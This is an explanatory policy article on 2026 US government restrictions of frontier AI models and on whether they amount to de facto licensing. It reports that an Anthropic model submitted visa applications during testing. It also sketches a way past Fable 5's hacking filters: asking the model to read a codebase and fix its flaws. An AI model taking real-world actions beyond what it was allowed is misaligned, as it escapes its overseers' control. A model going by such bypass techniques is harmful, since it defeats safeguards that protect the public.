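On June 9 Anthropic released the models Mythos 5, intended for government bodies and selected companies, and Fable 5, which was offered to everyone with filters to block dangerous hacking requests. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a single company that it needs a license for particular exports. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a license before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Violations carried criminal and civil penalties, and the letter stayed in force until Commerce revised or withdrew it.

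Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, Americans included.

The letter gave no specific reasons, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's filters, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other models on the market could also find. The administration says Amazon raised the concern and Anthropic failed to take it seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts without the government's test results. The US government had been among the groups that tested Fable 5's safeguards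 before its launch, but this early cooperation did not protect Anthropic.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of approved organizations from the license requirement for Mythos 5, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed off the market. Commerce withdrew the rest of the controls on June 30, and both models returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By then the company had trained new filters against the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic said that the filters stop the technique 99.9% of the time and that CAISI had tested them, CyberScoop reports. Anthropic expected the filters to block harmless programming requests more often too. Commerce kept the right to require licenses again, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

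### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce relied on two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows a license requirement when an export might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these provisions against every foreign person.

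It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A person in Canada who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but not the weights or source code. Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill now in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think the department lacks that authority today.

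Commerce could reply that foreign companies can distill a model by collecting its answers, so giving them access gives away the technology. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed. Showing a foreigner a finished program does not count as releasing its source code, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from the program.

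Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce exceeded its authority. The 2018 export law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules on judicial review, which makes such cases harder to bring. Commerce also withdrew the controls a week after the lawsuit began, so a judge may dismiss the case without deciding whether Commerce exceeded its authority.

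On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress, including Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, sent Lutnick twelve questions, listed in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same ability, whether Commerce had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and who would decide when the public got access back.

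Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House hearing in July that no other department had reviewed the letter and that none had to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review companies' applications for export licenses, so Commerce needed less outside review to impose the license requirement than to decide a single application under it. Kessler also said the decision came from the government's own evaluation of the risks, not from a phone call, and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments.

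### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26, after showing it to the government for about a month. Only around 20 companies could use it at first, and the government had approved their participation, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) says the request for these limits came from two White House offices and that it was unclear what a customer had to do to qualify. OpenAI accepted the limits as a short-term step but wrote that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

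On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The restrictions had lasted 12 days. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes the Axios report as proof that government approval had become normal practice.

The 60-day deadline in the June order fell on August 1. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but would not publish it, and several senators wrote to ask what it contained. In October the Federation of American Scientists objected that there were no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. Without them, an electric company that wanted early access to find flaws in its own systems would not know how to qualify, and a rejected company could not show that officials had made a mistake.

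### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29 the heads of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI) or their senior colleagues signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The term "Super Intelligence" comes from Trump, who told federal agencies the same day to stop saying "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outsider to check it again, and have independent board members oversee all of this. The monitoring covers biological and chemical risks as well as hacking, so the accord would cover Alder One's most worrying ability. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should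 police themselves.

Five days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is a vice chair. According to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, the task force first acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. Its leaders warned all AI companies that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrections "will not be tolerated".

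The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on February 12, 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, will build a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

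On December 3, the six companies and the task force agreed on dates for the accord, which previously had none. By December 31, each company is to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By January 31, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The last item is a meeting of independent board members to review compliance, which Stan notes the companies only aim to hold by then.

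| Measure | What it asks of developers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 order | Up to 30 days' access to models with strong hacking abilities | Voluntary |
| June 12 letter | A license before any foreign national uses Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Binding on Anthropic, with criminal and civil penalties, until Commerce withdrew it |
| June request to OpenAI | A limited preview of GPT-5.6 | A request, with no stated penalty |
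| August framework | Unpublished | Reportedly voluntary |
| October warning | Prompt reports of incidents, and corrections | No new rule behind it |
| September accord, with the December dates | Internal controls, outside auditors, board oversight | Voluntary, with no penalty |

Only the export controls on Anthropic were clearly binding, and they ended in June. The accord may still have a little legal weight. The FTC, whose chairman helps lead the task force, can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has punished companies for breaking published privacy promises. A company that advertised an outside audit but never hired an auditor might face a similar case.

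### The argument that this is licensing

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to a de facto licensing system, though no single step creates one. In his view, they let the president set the standards a model must meet, choose who gets early access and decide when the public may have it, without a statute and almost entirely in secret. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government shut down a competitor's models, and Conner is certain that OpenAI had noticed the shutdown.

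Conner also distrusts this administration in particular. The Defense Department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and has tried to label the company a risk to its supply chain. He writes that without public rules, officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and turn down the Democratic National Committee. He has no example of this happening. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

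The administration says that cooperation is voluntary and that the export controls were a separate response to a security risk. The text of the June order supports the first claim. Conner calls the controls a "stark contradiction" of the order, but the order disclaimed only the powers in Section 3, and Commerce acted under a different law.

Kessler's testimony makes it harder to believe that the voluntary path and the compulsory power are separate, because he described them as parts of one arrangement. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next lab come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

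### How the events compare with a license

Besides requiring prior permission, a fair licensing system has known criteria, gives reasons and allows appeals.

| | Anthropic, June 12 to 30 | OpenAI, June 26 to July 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior permission | Legally required for foreign users, but only after the models were on sale | Obtained before the broad launch, though no known rule required it |
| Known criteria | None published | None published |
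| Reasons | None specific in the letter; some spoken evidence | Security concerns, according to press reports |
| Appeal | Lawsuits, under an export law that limits them | No formal order to appeal |
| Revocation | Commerce could change the terms at any time | No formal permission to revoke, but export controls were available |

The June 12 letter created a license requirement, but it covered one company and began three days after release, so it worked much like a product recall. GPT-5.6 is the better example of *de facto* licensing, because the government chose the first customers and then cleared the general release, even though OpenAI's participation was legally voluntary. Both cases still resemble licensing, but the lack of criteria, reasons and appeals makes them worse than the licensing that Congress has considered.

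Whether OpenAI was really free to refuse depends on what it expected to happen if it did. Suppose officials ask Alder to limit Alder One to a few customers for 12 days. At $5.5 million a day, agreeing would delay at most $66 million of revenue. If refusing might lead to an 18-day shutdown costing $99 million, Alder should agree only if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above two in three. But the letter to Anthropic had no end date. If Alder expects a shutdown to last 60 days and cost $329 million, a chance of slightly more than one in five is enough to justify agreeing. An open-ended power therefore puts pressure on companies that never receive a letter, and a fixed time limit would reduce that pressure.

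Conner's description fits June and July well. It is less certain for the months since, because the August framework is secret, so outsiders cannot tell what happens to a company that declines to use it.

### What each side would change

Supporters of an agency conclude that the government will control dangerous models whether or not Congress passes a law, so Congress should write the rules. Anthropic took a version of this view in its June statement, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Commerce could apply published criteria and a judge could review its decisions, so none of his safeguards requires a new agency,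 and the events are stronger evidence for a statute than for a new regulator.

Opponents can use the same facts to argue against a licensing statute, because it would give officials clear authority for what they did under an export law of doubtful reach. The MONITOR Act would put the power to approve models in the Commerce Department, which sent the June 12 letter. Distrust of the department's methods isn't confined to one party. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that heard Kessler, complained that major policies were being made through private letters to single companies. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, criticized the administration for making policy case by case.

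An opponent of licensing would therefore narrow the existing power. Congress could declare that answering a foreign customer's question is not an export, or require other departments to approve any "is informed" letter about an AI model. Either change might have kept Fable 5 on sale in June. But the first would leave the government few quick ways to respond if a model on sale really did give foreign spies a dangerous new weapon.

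Under the supporters' safeguards, Anthropic could have tested Fable 5 against the government's published criteria before launch. Commerce would have had to explain in writing why it restricted this model when, by Anthropic's account, other models could find the same flaws. An expiry date, like those on emergency orders in the July FRONTIER Act, would have limited the company's losses. These safeguards do more than the opponents' proposals to make a decision fair, but they also make the power to restrict models easier to defend and so probably more lasting.

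Neither set of changes deals with a request like the one to OpenAI, which left no order for a court to review. The most useful safeguard in such cases would be a rule requiring officials to publish any request to delay or limit a model, and the reason for it, within a few days. They could withhold technical details that would help an attacker. The Federation of American Scientists suggests similar openness about trusted partners, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, publishing criteria based on what an organization does. A power company would qualify because it runs part of the electricity grid, but a political party presumably would not.

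### What would settle the disagreement

The August framework would be the most direct evidence. The administration's description is accurate on paper if the framework lets a developer decline the review without consequences, but Conner is right if it mentions export controls or lost government contracts.

A ruling on the lawsuit over Fable 5 would also help. If courts decide that access to a model is an export, Commerce can require a license for almost any American model with foreign users, and Congress's refusal to create a licensing agency will have prevented little. If they decide it isn't, officials will lose their main threat, and companies will find it easier to refuse requests.

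Whether the government treats AI companies equally is a separate issue. CAISI could give the same hacking tests to every leading model and publish the scores without the technical details. Restricting the highest-scoring models, whoever made them, would support the government's claim to be acting on security grounds, while restricting mainly companies in dispute with the administration would support the opponents' fear of misuse. Two cases in one summer are too few to show either pattern.

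If a developer refused a government request and released its model anyway, Commerce's response would reveal more than any document. OpenAI accepted the government's request in June, so its case does not show what that response would be. The accord's dates offer a weaker test. If one of the six companies has no outside auditor on January 1 and the only consequence is a complaint from the task force, the accord is voluntary, as the White House says.
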